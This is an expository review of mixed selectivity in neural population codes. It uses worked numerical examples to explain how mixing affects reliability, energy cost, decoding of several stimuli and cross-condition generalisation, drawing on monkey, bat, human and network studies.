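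Johnston and colleagues compare codes by their minimum distance, which is the distance between the points for the two conditions that are hardest to tell apart. The average distance between points predicts reliability poorly. If half of the conditions are crowded together and the other half are far apart, the crowded half will produce nearly all the errors. A code with every point at the average distance would usually make fewer errors.

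Any population can move its response patterns farther apart by firing more, since doubling every firing rate doubles every distance. But spikes use energy, so a fair comparison has to consider how far apart each code places its patterns for the energy it uses. Johnston and colleagues square each neuron's firing rate and add up the squares. They call the sum representation energy, and it equals the squared distance between the pattern and complete silence.

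### Three ways to encode an object

Suppose objects vary in shape, colour and size, with four values of each, giving 64 possible objects. In a pure code, each neuron responds to one value of one variable, such as red. This takes 12 neurons, and each object activates three of them. In another code, each neuron responds to a pair of values, such as red and square, regardless of size. There are three ways to pair the variables and 16 combinations for each pairing, so this code needs 48 neurons, and each object again activates three. A fully mixed code has one neuron for each complete object, so it needs 64 neurons, and each object activates only one.

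If the object's colour changes from red to blue, the red neuron in the pure code stops firing and the blue neuron starts. If an active neuron's firing rate counts as 1, the squared distance between the two patterns is 1 + 1 = 2. In the code for pairs, colour belongs to two of the three pairings. In each of those two, one neuron stops and another starts, so the squared distance is 4. In the fully mixed code, one neuron replaces another, so the squared distance is again 2.

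The same reasoning works for K variables with n values each, when every neuron responds to one combination of O variables:

neurons needed = C(K, O) · n^O

neurons active at a time = C(K, O)

squared distance after changing one variable = 2 · C(K − 1, O − 1)

There are C(K, O) ways to choose which variables to combine. Each choice needs a neuron for every one of the n^O combinations of values, and one of those neurons is active. A given variable takes part in C(K − 1, O − 1) of the choices, because its O − 1 partners come from the other K − 1 variables. Since C(K, O) equals (K/O) · C(K − 1, O − 1), dividing the squared distance by the number of active neurons leaves

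squared distance per active neuron = 2O/K

| Variables combined by each neuron (O) | Neurons needed | Active at a time | Squared distance | Squared distance per active neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 48 | 3 | 4 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 64 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

When only the colour changes, two of the three active neurons in the pure code keep firing as before, so their spikes don't help distinguish the two objects. In the code for pairs, this is true of only one of the three active neurons, and in the fully mixed code it is true of none.

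Counting active neurons gives the same answer as representation energy here only because every active neuron fires at a rate of 1. Codes with equal energy can use different numbers of spikes. A neuron that fires 10 spikes uses as much energy as two neurons that fire about seven each, or 14 in all. If the pure code fires three neurons at a rate of 1, the fully mixed code can fire its single neuron at √3, or about 1.7, using the same energy but fewer total spikes. Johnston and colleagues also compared the codes by total spikes and found a larger advantage for mixing.

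In their main simulations they instead used the variance of each neuron's firing rate across all the objects, summed over the population. This measure slightly favours the pure code. In the table's example, it changes the three ratios to about 0.89, 1.42 and 2.03. The order stays the same, but the fully mixed code's advantage over the pure code falls from a factor of 3 to about 2.3.

The argument also works without one active neuron per object, a pattern very different from the prefrontal recordings, in which cells were active across many conditions. Rotating the whole arrangement of points in activity space leaves every distance between them unchanged, and after a rotation nearly every neuron can respond to nearly every object. The argument depends on the points occupying many directions. Johnston and colleagues admit that it is less clear how a real circuit would produce the rotated version.

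### From distances to error rates

With independent, normally distributed noise in each neuron, the error rate is approximately

error rate ≈ N · Q(SNR · √(O/2K))

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, here the square root of the representation energy divided by the variance of the noise. Q(x) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard normal distribution exceeds x, and N is the number of objects at the minimum distance. N is nine in the pure code and the code for pairs, where the closest objects are those that differ in one variable, and 63 in the fully mixed code, where all other objects are equally close.

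For an SNR of 9, the formula gives about one error in 900 for the pure code, one in a million for the code for pairs, and one in 160 million for the fully mixed code. The differences are large because the tail of the normal distribution falls off quickly. The fully mixed code has seven times as many neighbours that could be mistaken for the right answer, but each mistake is so unlikely that this hardly matters.

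Johnston and colleagues checked the formula by simulating codes for three variables with five values each and for five variables with three values each. Codes that mixed more variables made fewer errors at every noise level, except when the noise was so strong that every code performed at chance or so weak that none made errors. The simulations used 5,000 to 10,000 trials for each code and noise level, which is too few to measure an error rate of one in a million. The paper's claim that pure codes make several orders of magnitude more errors therefore relies on the formula, which matched the simulations closely when the noise was weak. Simulations with two kinds of noise closer to the randomness of real spikes gave similar results.

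A more important assumption is that the noise enters after the mixing. If a red square already looks orange when it reaches the population, no code can repair the mistake, and in the simulations this kind of error hurt all the codes equally. Noise that switched incoming signals on or off at random hurt the mixed codes more, presumably because a neuron for a combination needs all of its inputs to be right. Mixed codes still did better in many cases when there was also noise after the mixing, but when that later noise was weak, the fully mixed code made more errors than the others. Real mixing neurons take their input from other unreliable neurons, so the size of the benefit depends on how much of the noise comes before the mixing and how much after.

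### The price in neurons

The fully mixed code would always be the best choice if the number of neurons didn't matter. With six variables and ten values each, a pure code needs 60 neurons, a code for pairs needs 1,500 and a fully mixed code needs a million. Johnston and colleagues compared such figures with the approximate number of neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and found that codes with some mixing need no more neurons than that for a wide range of variables and values.

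Neurons also use energy when they are silent, because cells have to maintain themselves. To include this, Johnston and colleagues charge one unit for each neuron and add the cost of firing. What remains of the energy budget after upkeep goes into firing, so the squared distance that a code can afford is proportional to

(O/K) · (budget − neurons)

In the example with 64 objects, a budget of 84 units leaves 72 for firing in the pure code and 36 in the code for pairs. The code for pairs gets twice as much squared distance from each of these units, so both codes reach the same total. Above 84 units the code for pairs is better, and above 96 the fully mixed code is better still. For any number of variables and values, some form of mixing beats the pure code once the budget exceeds n²K² units, and often earlier. Below that, upkeep can be an argument for specialised neurons.

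This comparison puts no limit on how strongly one neuron can fire, which helps the pure code because it has only a few neurons to carry all its firing. With a realistic limit, the pure code would need more neurons to reach a high level of total firing, and maintaining them would also take energy. Johnston and colleagues therefore regard the comparison as a hard test for mixing.

### Rare errors can be large ones

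Counting errors is a reasonable way to judge a code when all mistakes are equally bad. For example, mistaking a hat for a sock is no worse than mistaking it for a glove. But if a line is tilted at 90 degrees, an estimate of 100 is much better than one of 180. The fully mixed code places every object at the same distance from every other, so when it fails, the answer is random.

Johnston and colleagues measured the average squared error in simulations with three variables of ten values each. At low energy, the pure code and the code for pairs had lower error than the fully mixed code. At high energy, the fully mixed code had the lowest error because it rarely made mistakes. When they simulated neurons that respond to a range of neighbouring values, as many visual cells do, wider ranges made errors more frequent but smaller, and the fully mixed code benefited most. Codes that combine some but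 not all of the variables also represent similar objects with similar activity, which Johnston and colleagues expect to make learning and generalisation easier.

### What recordings should show

If mixing improves reliability, neurons should combine variables even when the animal's task does not require it. Johnston and colleagues looked for this in recordings from an earlier experiment on the lateral intraparietal area, a region of monkey parietal cortex involved in eye movements and visual decisions. The monkeys classified moving dots into one of two learned categories and remembered the category until a second set of dots appeared. Between the two sets, they sometimes had to look towards one of two places, and the direction of this eye movement was unrelated to the category.

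Of the 61 neurons analysed, 40 were tuned to the category or the eye movement alone, and 31 were tuned to at least one combination of the two, with some cells in both counts. The task never required the combination, so this mixing is what the theory predicts. It is weak evidence, however, because the analysis did not measure whether mixing made the monkeys' decisions or the neural signals more reliable. The result is also compatible with the view of Rigotti, Fusi and Miller that mixing prepares a population of neurons for tasks the animal has not met. Whether the cells appear mixed at all also depends on the analysis. Vaccari and colleagues describe the original study as having found that individual cells encoded the category and the eye movement independently.

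The theory also predicts that neurons should combine fewer variables when each variable has more values, because the number of neurons needed grows as n^O, where n is the number of values per variable and O is the number of variables combined. Johnston and colleagues note that cells in primary visual cortex seem to combine a few finely graded variables, such as angle and spacing, while prefrontal cells combine more variables with only a few categories each. But experimenters tend to choose tasks that fit this pattern, and they rarely record from both areas in the same task. Vaccari and colleagues summarise two later studies that found more nonlinear mixing in prefrontal than in parietal neurons. The theory predicts this difference if prefrontal codes are coarser, but Vaccari and colleagues report an anatomical explanation, that prefrontal neurons have unusually large dendritic trees on which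 to combine inputs.

A better test comes from bats, whose head-direction cells signal where the head is pointing. In *Optimal dynamic coding by mixed-dimensionality neurons in the head-direction system of bats*, Finkelstein, Ulanovsky and colleagues (2018) calculated that neurons tuned to a combination of horizontal and vertical angle are more robust when the direction changes quickly, leaving little time to collect spikes. Over longer periods, pure neurons, which are tuned to only one of the angles, represent the direction more efficiently. With 100 neurons, for example, a pure code can distinguish 50 values of each angle, while a code with one neuron for each combination can distinguish only 10.

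In their recordings, many cells switched between pure and combined tuning. The population shifted towards combined tuning when the bat turned its head quickly and towards pure tuning when it turned slowly. This is more informative than finding mixed neurons in one task, because the amount of mixing changed with the need for a quick and reliable signal. Other things may also change when a bat turns its head quickly, so the finding doesn't prove that the need for reliability caused the switching.

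### When neurons average several stimuli

Mixing can also make a message less reliable. Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, studied what happens when an animal sees two stimuli together and has to recover each one. In many visual areas, a neuron's response to a pair of stimuli is close to a weighted average of its responses to each of them alone:

rate = w · f(s₁) + (1 − w) · f(s₂)

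Here s₁ and s₂ are the two stimuli, such as two directions of motion, and f is the neuron's tuning curve. Half the model neurons give the larger weight, w, to the first stimulus, and the other half give it to the second. When w is 1 there is no mixing, and when w is 0.5 every neuron weights the stimuli equally.

Orhan and Ma reduce the problem to two neurons to show what goes wrong. Leaving out the tuning curves, the responses are

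r₁ = w · s₁ + (1 − w) · s₂

r₂ = (1 − w) · s₁ + w · s₂

Suppose that s₁ is 10, s₂ is 20 and w is 0.6. Without noise, r₁ is 14 and r₂ is 16, and a decoder can solve the two equations to recover 10 and 20. If noise raises r₁ from 14 to 15, the solution becomes 13 and 18. Without mixing, the same noise would have raised the first estimate by 1 and left the second unchanged. Mixing preserves the sum of the stimuli but multiplies their difference by 2w − 1. The decoder has to divide by that factor to recover the difference, which magnifies the noise. With independent noise in the two neurons, the variance of each estimate is 13 times as large at w = 0.6 as without mixing. At w = 0.5, both neurons carry the same signal, and no decoder can separate the stimuli.

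In the full model, with thousands of neurons and realistic tuning curves, Orhan and Ma calculated the lowest variance that an unbiased estimate of each stimulus could reach. Changing from no mixing to equal weights increased this variance more than either halving the neurons' gain (the strength of their responses) or doubling their Fano factor (the ratio of a neuron's response variance to its mean response). Mixing reduced accuracy even when the two stimuli were as different as possible, which is close to the best case for it. When they were similar, accuracy could fall by several orders of magnitude, because a small change in one stimulus then affects almost the same neurons as a small change in the other. Mixing didn't change the total response, so weaker firing can't explain the loss.

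Orhan and Ma suggest that this is why attention seems to work mainly by selecting one stimulus, which moves w towards 1, and less by strengthening responses or reducing noise. The loss of accuracy also grows with the number of stimuli, which might help explain why people perform worse when they keep track of more items. Giving neurons a wider variety of weights recovers some of the accuracy. Noise shared between the two groups can also help, since it partly cancels when the decoder compares the groups.

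### Why combining helps and averaging hurts

Orhan and Ma mix the values of one variable across two stimuli, while Johnston and colleagues mostly consider several variables of one stimulus. More importantly, the neurons mix differently. Orhan and Ma use a weighted average, which is linear mixed selectivity because it sums separate effects. Johnston and colleagues group additive mixing with pure selectivity, and their argument applies only to neurons that respond to particular combinations. Their derivation does not require the K variables to belong to the same object, so it would also apply to neurons that each respond to one direction of motion on the left together with one on the right. Such neurons would make the pair easier to decode, but many more of them would be needed, whereas Orhan and Ma keep the number of neurons fixed.

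The averaging in the two-neuron example squashes activity space along the direction that separates the stimuli. The linear step in the model of Johnston and colleagues can only rotate or rescale the whole arrangement, so it can't bring two points together while leaving the others in place. Linear mixing also does no harm if it avoids the squashing. Orhan and Ma found that, with independent noise, the best weights make changes in the two stimuli move the activity in perpendicular directions. One neuron that adds the stimuli and another that subtracts them would meet this condition, but averaging can't because all its weights are positive.

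The studies also measure different things. Orhan and Ma calculate the variance of estimates on a continuous scale, using a bound that a decoder is guaranteed to reach only when noise is low. Johnston and colleagues mostly count wrong identifications. This difference doesn't explain the opposite results, because Johnston and colleagues found that combination neurons also help when a decoder needs only one of the variables.

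In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of artificial networks, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between recovering separate stimuli and classifying combinations of them. Mixing can help with classification by raising the dimensionality of a population's activity, but it can also make the separate stimuli harder to recover. Orhan and Ma suggest that mixing may suit tasks that need some function of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves, though Shi and colleagues note that Orhan and Ma did not derive this benefit. Orhan and Ma's two-neuron example shows a limited version of it, since mixing leaves the estimate of the stimuli's sum as accurate as before.

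How often the brain loses information through averaging depends on whether neurons really average. *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli* reports that most cells in the monkey's middle temporal area, which processes motion, responded mainly to one of two stimuli at a time. When an experimenter pools a cell's spikes over time, a cell that switches between stimuli can look as though it averages them. A decoder that could tell which stimulus each cell was signalling at each moment would avoid much of the loss that Orhan and Ma describe.

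Recordings from the same area show the predicted difficulty with similar stimuli. In *Neural coding of multiple motion speeds in visual cortical area MT*, a decoder could often recover the speeds of two overlapping stimuli when one speed was four times the other, but it did poorly when both were fast. When one speed was only twice the other, it could hardly separate them except at very low speeds.

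Populations that don't mix at all also have trouble with several stimuli at once. If one group of neurons signals shape and another signals colour, a red square with a blue triangle produces the same activity as a blue square with a red triangle. Neurons that respond to combinations of shape and colour would distinguish the two scenes. When the information is spread over two brain regions, the brain has to work out which signals belong together, such as which car horn came from which car. Johnston and Freedman (2023), in *Redundant representations are required to disambiguate simultaneously presented complex stimuli*, propose that both regions represent some of the same variables. If one region encodes each horn's pitch and position and the other encodes each car's colour and position, the shared position links the sound to the car.

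## The view that mixing must be limited so that knowledge generalises

The fully mixed code is reliable, but because it places all objects equally far apart, it does not capture what they have in common. Suppose an animal learns that red objects are edible and blue ones are not, but has only seen square ones. In the fully mixed code, learning changes the readout's weights for the neurons that respond to red squares and blue squares. A red circle activates a different neuron, whose weight has not changed, so the readout does no better than chance. In the pure code, the red neuron fires for squares and circles alike, so what the animal learned applies to red circles without further training. The code for pairs falls in between, because its neurons for combinations of colour and size still help with a red circle, but its neuron for red circles does not.

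Supporters of mixing recognised this drawback early. In their 2016 review, Fusi and colleagues contrasted a high-dimensional arrangement that generalises poorly with a low-dimensional one that generalises well. Much of the later work on the problem comes from the same circle of researchers, so it revises their theory more than it opposes it.

### How many inputs a neuron should respond to

In *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization-discrimination trade-off*, Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) studied model neurons that mix two sources of information through random connections. Each neuron's threshold sets its coding level, f, the fraction of inputs it responds to. A population with a low f is sparse.

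A small example shows why f matters. Let the picture and the rule each take the value −1 or +1, and suppose a neuron weights them by 3 and 2 and adds the results. The four possible totals are 5, 1, −1 and −5. With a threshold of 0, the neuron is active for half of the conditions and its activity depends only on the picture, like that of a pure neuron. With a threshold of 3, it is active only when both values are +1, so it signals a combination. Higher thresholds therefore help a readout tell combinations apart.

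They also make the neurons more sensitive to noise. If two noisy versions of the same input have a correlation of 0.9, and each neuron's total is normally distributed, then when f is 0.5 about 14 percent of the neurons respond to one version and not the other, compared with 50 percent for two unrelated inputs. The responses to the two versions therefore differ 29 percent as much as the responses to unrelated inputs. When f is 0.1, the percentages are about 6 and 18, and the ratio rises to 35 percent. In the original input the ratio was only 10 percent. *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations* also reports that random expansion amplifies the variability of its input, and amplifies it more when the expanded activity is sparser.

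Barak and colleagues found that the best coding level depends on the task but was close to 0.1 in all the realistic situations they analysed. The prefrontal neurons that Rigotti and colleagues recorded seem less sparse, since they were typically active across many of the 24 conditions. However, their graded firing rates are hard to compare with model neurons that are either on or off.

Barak and colleagues use "generalisation" to mean giving the same response to noisy variations of a familiar input. An animal that sees a red circle for the first time has a harder problem, because the combination of colour and shape is new.

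### Training on some conditions and testing on others

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, measured this harder kind of generalisation. In an ordinary decoding test, researchers train a linear readout on some trials from every condition and test it on other trials from the same conditions. To measure cross-condition generalisation, they leave whole conditions out of training. For example, they might train a readout to distinguish two pictures under rule 1, then test whether it still distinguishes them under rule 2. The score is the readout's accuracy on the left-out conditions, averaged over the possible ways of choosing them. Bernardi and colleagues call a variable "abstract" if this score is significantly higher than it would be with the conditions at random places in activity space. Osako and colleagues used similar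 logic to test the two memories in mice.

Three neurons are enough to show how the score depends on mixing. With S for the picture and C for the rule, as before, let their firing rates be

r₁ = S

r₂ = C

r₃ = g · (S xor C)

where S xor C is 1 if exactly one of S and C is 1, and 0 otherwise. The first two neurons are pure, and g sets the strength of the third neuron's response to combinations. (Here g is the height of that response, not the coefficient of S·C.) When g is 0, the four conditions form a flat square. Raising g lifts two opposite corners.

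Now train a readout for the picture under rule 1, where C is 0. Picture A evokes the rates (0, 0, g·0), or silence, and picture B evokes (1, 0, g). The readout that best separates them under equal noise has weights 1, 0 and g, with a threshold halfway between the two totals, at (1 + g²)/2. Under rule 2, picture A evokes (0, 1, g) and picture B evokes (1, 1, 0), so their totals are g² and 1. The readout classifies both correctly if

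g² < (1 + g²)/2 < 1

which is true only when g is below 1. Exclusive-or, meanwhile, is readable from neuron 3 for any g above 0, provided there is no noise. A slightly bent square therefore allows both the generalisation and the extra split.

At g = 1 the four points are all equally far apart, and the readout's totals under rule 2 fall exactly on the threshold. Above 1 it gets both pictures wrong, because the picture and the exclusive-or always have the same value under rule 1, so the training trials are consistent with reporting either one. The shape of the activity determines which one the readout reports under rule 2. It reports the picture when g is below 1 and the exclusive-or when g is above 1.

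Noise narrows the useful range of g. The table shows the accuracy of the two readouts when each neuron has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.1. The exclusive-or readout uses only neuron 3, with a threshold at g/2. The table leaves out readouts that get one condition wrong in order to get the other three right.

| g | Picture under the new rule, noise 0.2 | Exclusive-or, noise 0.2 | Picture under the new rule, noise 0.1 | Exclusive-or, noise 0.1 |
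|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 73% | 100% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 89% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 81% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

With the larger noise, at least one of the two abilities must lose some accuracy, but with the smaller noise, a g of 0.5 reduces accuracy by almost nothing. Four copies of each neuron, with independent noise, would have the same effect as halving the noise, so a large population can combine the two abilities more easily than a small one. Bernardi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with eight conditions, which they placed at the corners of a cube before pushing each corner in a random direction. When noise was low, a wide range of distortions left both generalisation and shattering dimensionality (a linear readout's average accuracy over the possible splits) close to their maximum, but when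 noise was high, increasing one reduced the other.

They also used a measure that requires no trained readout. The parallelism score compares the direction from picture A to picture B under rule 1 with the same direction under rule 2, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. In the three-neuron example these directions are (1, 0, g) and (1, 0, −g), so the score is

(1 − g²)/(1 + g²)

It falls from 1 for the flat square to 0 at g = 1, where generalisation also fails. In real data the results of the two measures can differ. For instance, generalisation can still fail when the directions are parallel if the untrained conditions lie much closer together than the trained ones.

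### Monkeys and a context that nobody signals

Bernardi and colleagues' experiment required both abilities. Two monkeys held down a button while one of four familiar images appeared. They had to release the button after two of the images disappeared and keep holding it after the other two. Correct responses to two of the images earned a drink, while correct responses to the remaining two earned no reward but avoided a time-out and a repeat of the trial.

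After 50 to 70 trials the context changed without warning. The correct response reversed for all four images, and the reward changed for two of them. The monkey had to combine the image and the context, as in the exclusive-or problem, because neither alone determined the correct response.

The monkeys performed below chance on the first image after a switch, as expected. But after seeing one or more outcomes change, they inferred that the others had changed too, and did better than chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context. They went on to get about 90 percent of trials right.

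The four images and two contexts gave eight conditions, each with a unique combination of context, value (reward or no reward) and action. Eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and three of these splits correspond to the three variables. If the conditions formed a perfect cube with one edge for each variable, a linear readout could make only seven of the 35 splits without error, even with no noise.

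The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is important for memory. They analysed activity in two 900-millisecond windows. The first ended just before neurons could respond to the new image, so value and action in that window refer to the previous trial. The second began 100 milliseconds after the image appeared.

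| | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal | Anterior cingulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 629 | 414 | 335 |
| Shattering dimensionality before the image | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Variables that generalised before the image | context, value | context, value, action | context, value, action |
| Shattering dimensionality after the image | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Variables that generalised after the image | context, value, action | value, action | value, action, context (very weakly) |

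Before the image appeared, a linear readout could perform most of the 35 splits better than chance, but very few of them generalised, mainly those that mattered for the task. In the anterior cingulate cortex, for example, a readout decoded context with an accuracy of about 0.9 in the ordinary test and about 0.8 in conditions left out of its training. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after the image appeared, ordinary decoding of context was also about 0.9, but generalisation was at chance, so a readout would have to learn context separately for each combination.

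Bernardi and colleagues tested whether a perfect box-shaped arrangement could explain the results. For each area, they simulated 100 datasets from such an arrangement, adjusting its sides until the three variables generalised as well as they did in the recordings. The shattering dimensionality of the recorded activity was higher than in every simulation, by more than ten times the standard deviation across simulations. The recorded activity therefore departs from a box shape enough for a readout to use the difference. This comparison depends partly on the simulated noise, which was equally strong in every direction, whereas real noise may not be.

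The bend may help with the decision. Shattering dimensionality rose after the image appeared, while context stopped generalising in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and nearly stopped in the anterior cingulate. Based on the three-neuron example, we would expect these changes if the neurons began to mix image and context more strongly. But information about value and action appeared so soon after information about the image that the researchers could not isolate the moment of decision. They leave the explanation to future recordings with more neurons.

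### Errors and new situations

If generalisation matters to the animal, it should be worse when the animal makes a mistake. In the window before the image, the generalisation score for context was lower on error trials in all three areas, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate. Bernardi and colleagues found that ordinary decoding of context, by contrast, did not differ significantly between correct and error trials.

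The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because ordinary decoding also fell, by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053. In the two cortical areas, that is almost as much as generalisation fell. The estimates for ordinary decoding were simply noisier, with standard deviations about three times as large. The experiment shows that generalisation is related to performance, but not that it fell more than the information about context did.

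A second limit is that the conditions were new only to the readout. The monkeys had already met all eight many times and mastered the task before recording began. They could also have made their inferences from a large memorised table of trial sequences, without any general idea of context. Bernardi and colleagues suggest a direct test, which would teach a monkey to associate a new cue with three of the four conditions in each context, then check whether it applies the cue to the fourth the first time they appear together. They expect such experiments to be very hard, because each session would need many situations that are new to the animal.

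*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis and colleagues, 2024) is closer to this ideal, because it compared sessions in which people made the inference with sessions in which they did not. The study recorded single neurons in neurosurgical patients with electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The patients learned which response went with each image in a task that, like the monkeys', had two hidden contexts with reversed associations. After an unannounced switch of context, a patient who understood this structure could respond correctly to images before experiencing their new associations.

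Courellis and colleagues studied neurons in the hippocampus, amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal cortex. Only the hippocampus represented several variables at once, including the hidden context and things the patients could observe directly, in a form that generalised. It did so only when patients had learned to make the inference, and the geometry of the representation was similar whether they learned by trial and error or from spoken instructions. *The shape of our thoughts*, the research team's account of the work, suggests that the hippocampus is important for acquiring abstract knowledge quickly and using it.

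This ties the geometry to a particular ability more closely than the monkey experiment does. It is still a correlation, and patients who make the inference may also be more attentive or have learned the task better in other ways. The two studies also found different results in the frontal lobe. The coding of context generalised there in monkeys, but not in the frontal areas sampled in humans. The monkeys' long training or differences in electrode placement might explain this.

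### How training on several tasks can flatten activity

Nothing in the brain's wiring obviously favours a square over a tetrahedron, so the geometry needs an explanation. One clue comes from a simulated network that Bernardi and colleagues trained to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even, and whether they were larger than 4. There are 35 ways to split the eight digits into two equal groups. Only the two splits that the network had to report became abstract, meaning that they generalised significantly in its last hidden layer, though a linear readout could perform all 35 with an average accuracy of 0.96.

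Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, turned this into a general explanation. They described each stimulus by five continuous variables, such as the colour and shape of a berry, and then used a first network to scramble the variables into sparse responses to combinations, with only about 4 percent of units active for each stimulus. This raised the dimensionality from five to about 190, measured by the participation ratio. The ratio is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each principal direction, so activity spread equally over k directions gives a value of k. Readouts of the scrambled activity that were trained on one half of the stimuli did much worse on the other half.

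A second network received this scrambled activity and learned to perform several tasks at once. Each task divided the stimuli into two classes with a flat boundary at a random angle in the space of the original five variables. After training, the researchers used the layer just before the output to test how well new classifications generalised from one half of the stimuli to the other.

With one task, the activity in that layer collapsed along a single line, which was enough for that task but useless for most others. With two tasks, a flat two-dimensional arrangement began to appear. With eight, new classifications generalised with more than 90 percent accuracy. With nine, a linear readout could predict the exact value of a variable in the untrained half, explaining more than 80 percent of its variance, though the tasks had only yes-or-no answers. The network also needed fewer examples to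 learn a new task. Tasks that applied to only part of the stimulus space had a similar effect, but it took 14 of them.

The explanation lies in what the tasks share. In a simplified version of the network, training minimises

L(x) = ½ Σ [sign(Ax) − W·r(x)]²

where x holds the D original variables, A holds the random boundaries of the P tasks, r(x) is the activity in the layer before the output, W holds the output weights, and the sum runs over the tasks. The network makes L small by strengthening a part of r(x) that is a linear transformation of the correct answers. Ten tasks have ten answers, but all of them depend on the same five variables, so the answers vary mainly along five directions. In general the number is approximately the smaller of P and D. Training amplifies those directions until they dominate the layer, and because they follow the original variables, what a readout learns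 in one region applies in another.

The result depends on the kind of task. Johnston and Fusi also divided the stimulus space into a grid and assigned each cell to one of two classes at random. Exclusive-or is one of the simplest tasks of this kind. The answers to one grid task are almost unrelated to the answers to another, and a network trained only on grid tasks did not recover the original variables. When the network learned 15 flat-boundary tasks as well, however, generalisation stayed strong even with more than 45 grid tasks. Training produced the bent square described earlier, with one shared arrangement for all the flat-boundary tasks and a smaller nonlinear part for the grid tasks.

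Whether animals face the right mixture of tasks is an empirical question. Johnston and Fusi argue that natural behaviour is full of related decisions, such as judging the ripeness of many kinds of fruit, but they note that almost nobody has recorded from animals performing more than a couple of distinct tasks. Some support comes from vision research. *Neural Population Geometry and Optimal Coding of Tasks with Shared Latent Structure* (2024) considers tasks of the same flat-boundary kind, and its theory accurately predicted how well readouts would generalise from recordings in the macaque ventral stream, the visual pathway that supports object recognition.

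### How much of the mixing is nonlinear

On this view, the brain's responses need a large linear part and a smaller nonlinear one, but researchers disagree about what recordings show. Vaccari and colleagues write that neurophysiologists have found little linear mixing, while Bernardi and colleagues write that the linear part of single neurons' responses dominates in many situations.

Much of this conflict may come from counting neurons in one case and measuring the size of effects in the other. For the nonlinear mixed neuron in the first table of firing rates, the separate effects of picture and rule account for 93 percent of the variance among the four rates, and their combination accounts for the other 7 percent. If g were 1 instead of 10, the combination would account for about 0.2 percent, but a statistical test with enough trials would still classify the neuron as nonlinear. A population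 could therefore consist almost entirely of nonlinear mixed neurons and still be nearly flat.

The effect of nonlinear mixing on generalisation also depends on whether neurons share the same nonlinear responses. If the nonlinear parts vary independently from neuron to neuron, they spread over many directions and interfere little with generalisation, but if many neurons share them, they add up in one direction and bend the population's activity more strongly. Bernardi and colleagues warn that analyses of one neuron at a time miss these correlations. Shattering dimensionality can instead overstate the bend, because it can be high when the bend is small. In their recordings, the number of large principal directions was sometimes low while shattering dimensionality was high, especially before the image appeared.

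It is also unclear which neurons support generalisation. In the monkey recordings, generalisation did not depend especially on the few pure neurons. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* links it to linear mixed neurons, in parts of the amygdala and anterior cingulate cortex where readouts for both the content of a gaze and the social state generalised. But pure neurons and linear mixed neurons can support generalisation equally well, because rotating a flat square does not change how well a linear readout works.

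The right amount of mixing may also differ between animals and change with training. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* used the geometry of activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to reveal different strategies that can produce the same level of performance. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* treats random mixing and a minimal, task-specific selectivity as two extremes between which a population might move as it learns. A small nonlinearity in neurons' responses becomes more useful as a readout draws on more neurons. Judging whether a population mixes enough therefore requires knowing how many of its neurons send input to a downstream cell, which these recordings can't show.

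## The view that mixing follows from random wiring

Some mixing might be useful for flexibility, reliability and generalisation, but a neuron could also mix variables simply because it receives many inputs and nothing sorts them. A cortical neuron typically has thousands of inputs, and if they come from cells that respond to different things, its firing will depend on several of those things at once. On this view, mixed neurons are not evidence that mixing has a purpose, and pure neurons need an explanation instead.

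In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, the neuroscientist Anne Churchland says that a less structured brain is easier to organise because "you don't need precise targeting of axons", the fibres that carry a neuron's output to other cells. For a neuron to respond to only one variable, growing axons would have to find the cells that handle their own variable and avoid all the others. The argument makes loose wiring plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of the mixing in real recordings comes from it.

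### What a threshold does to random weights

Suppose a neuron has four inputs, which signal picture A, picture B, rule 1 and rule 2, and chance gives them strengths of 2, 5, 1 and 5. The neuron's total input is 3 for picture A under rule 1, 6 for picture B under rule 1, 7 for picture A under rule 2 and 10 for picture B under rule 2. These totals show linear mixed selectivity, because switching from picture A to picture B adds 3 under either rule. The total would depend on the rule alone only if the two picture inputs were equally strong, which almost never happens with random strengths.

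If the neuron also has a firing threshold between 7 and 10, it fires only for picture B under rule 2. If the threshold is between 3 and 6, it fires for every combination except picture A under rule 1. Both are examples of nonlinear mixed selectivity. Only a threshold between 6 and 7 makes the neuron act like a pure neuron, firing under rule 2 but not under rule 1, whatever the picture.

More generally, let x be the smaller of the two differences in input strength (here 3, for the pictures) and y the larger (here 4, for the rules). The neuron is selective when its threshold falls within a range of width x + y. Thresholds in 2x of that range produce nonlinear mixing, and those in the remaining y − x produce pure selectivity. If the strengths are normally distributed and the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the neuron will be nonlinear mixed about 56 percent of the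 time. Real firing rates rise gradually instead of jumping at a threshold, so a cell that looks pure here would usually still respond somewhat to the other variable.

Random wiring can produce neurons that look specialised as well as mixed ones. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) reports that random networks developed selectivity like that recorded in mouse parietal cortex. It also notes that theorists have long known that random connections could produce a preference for lines at one angle, the property that Hubel and Wiesel made famous.

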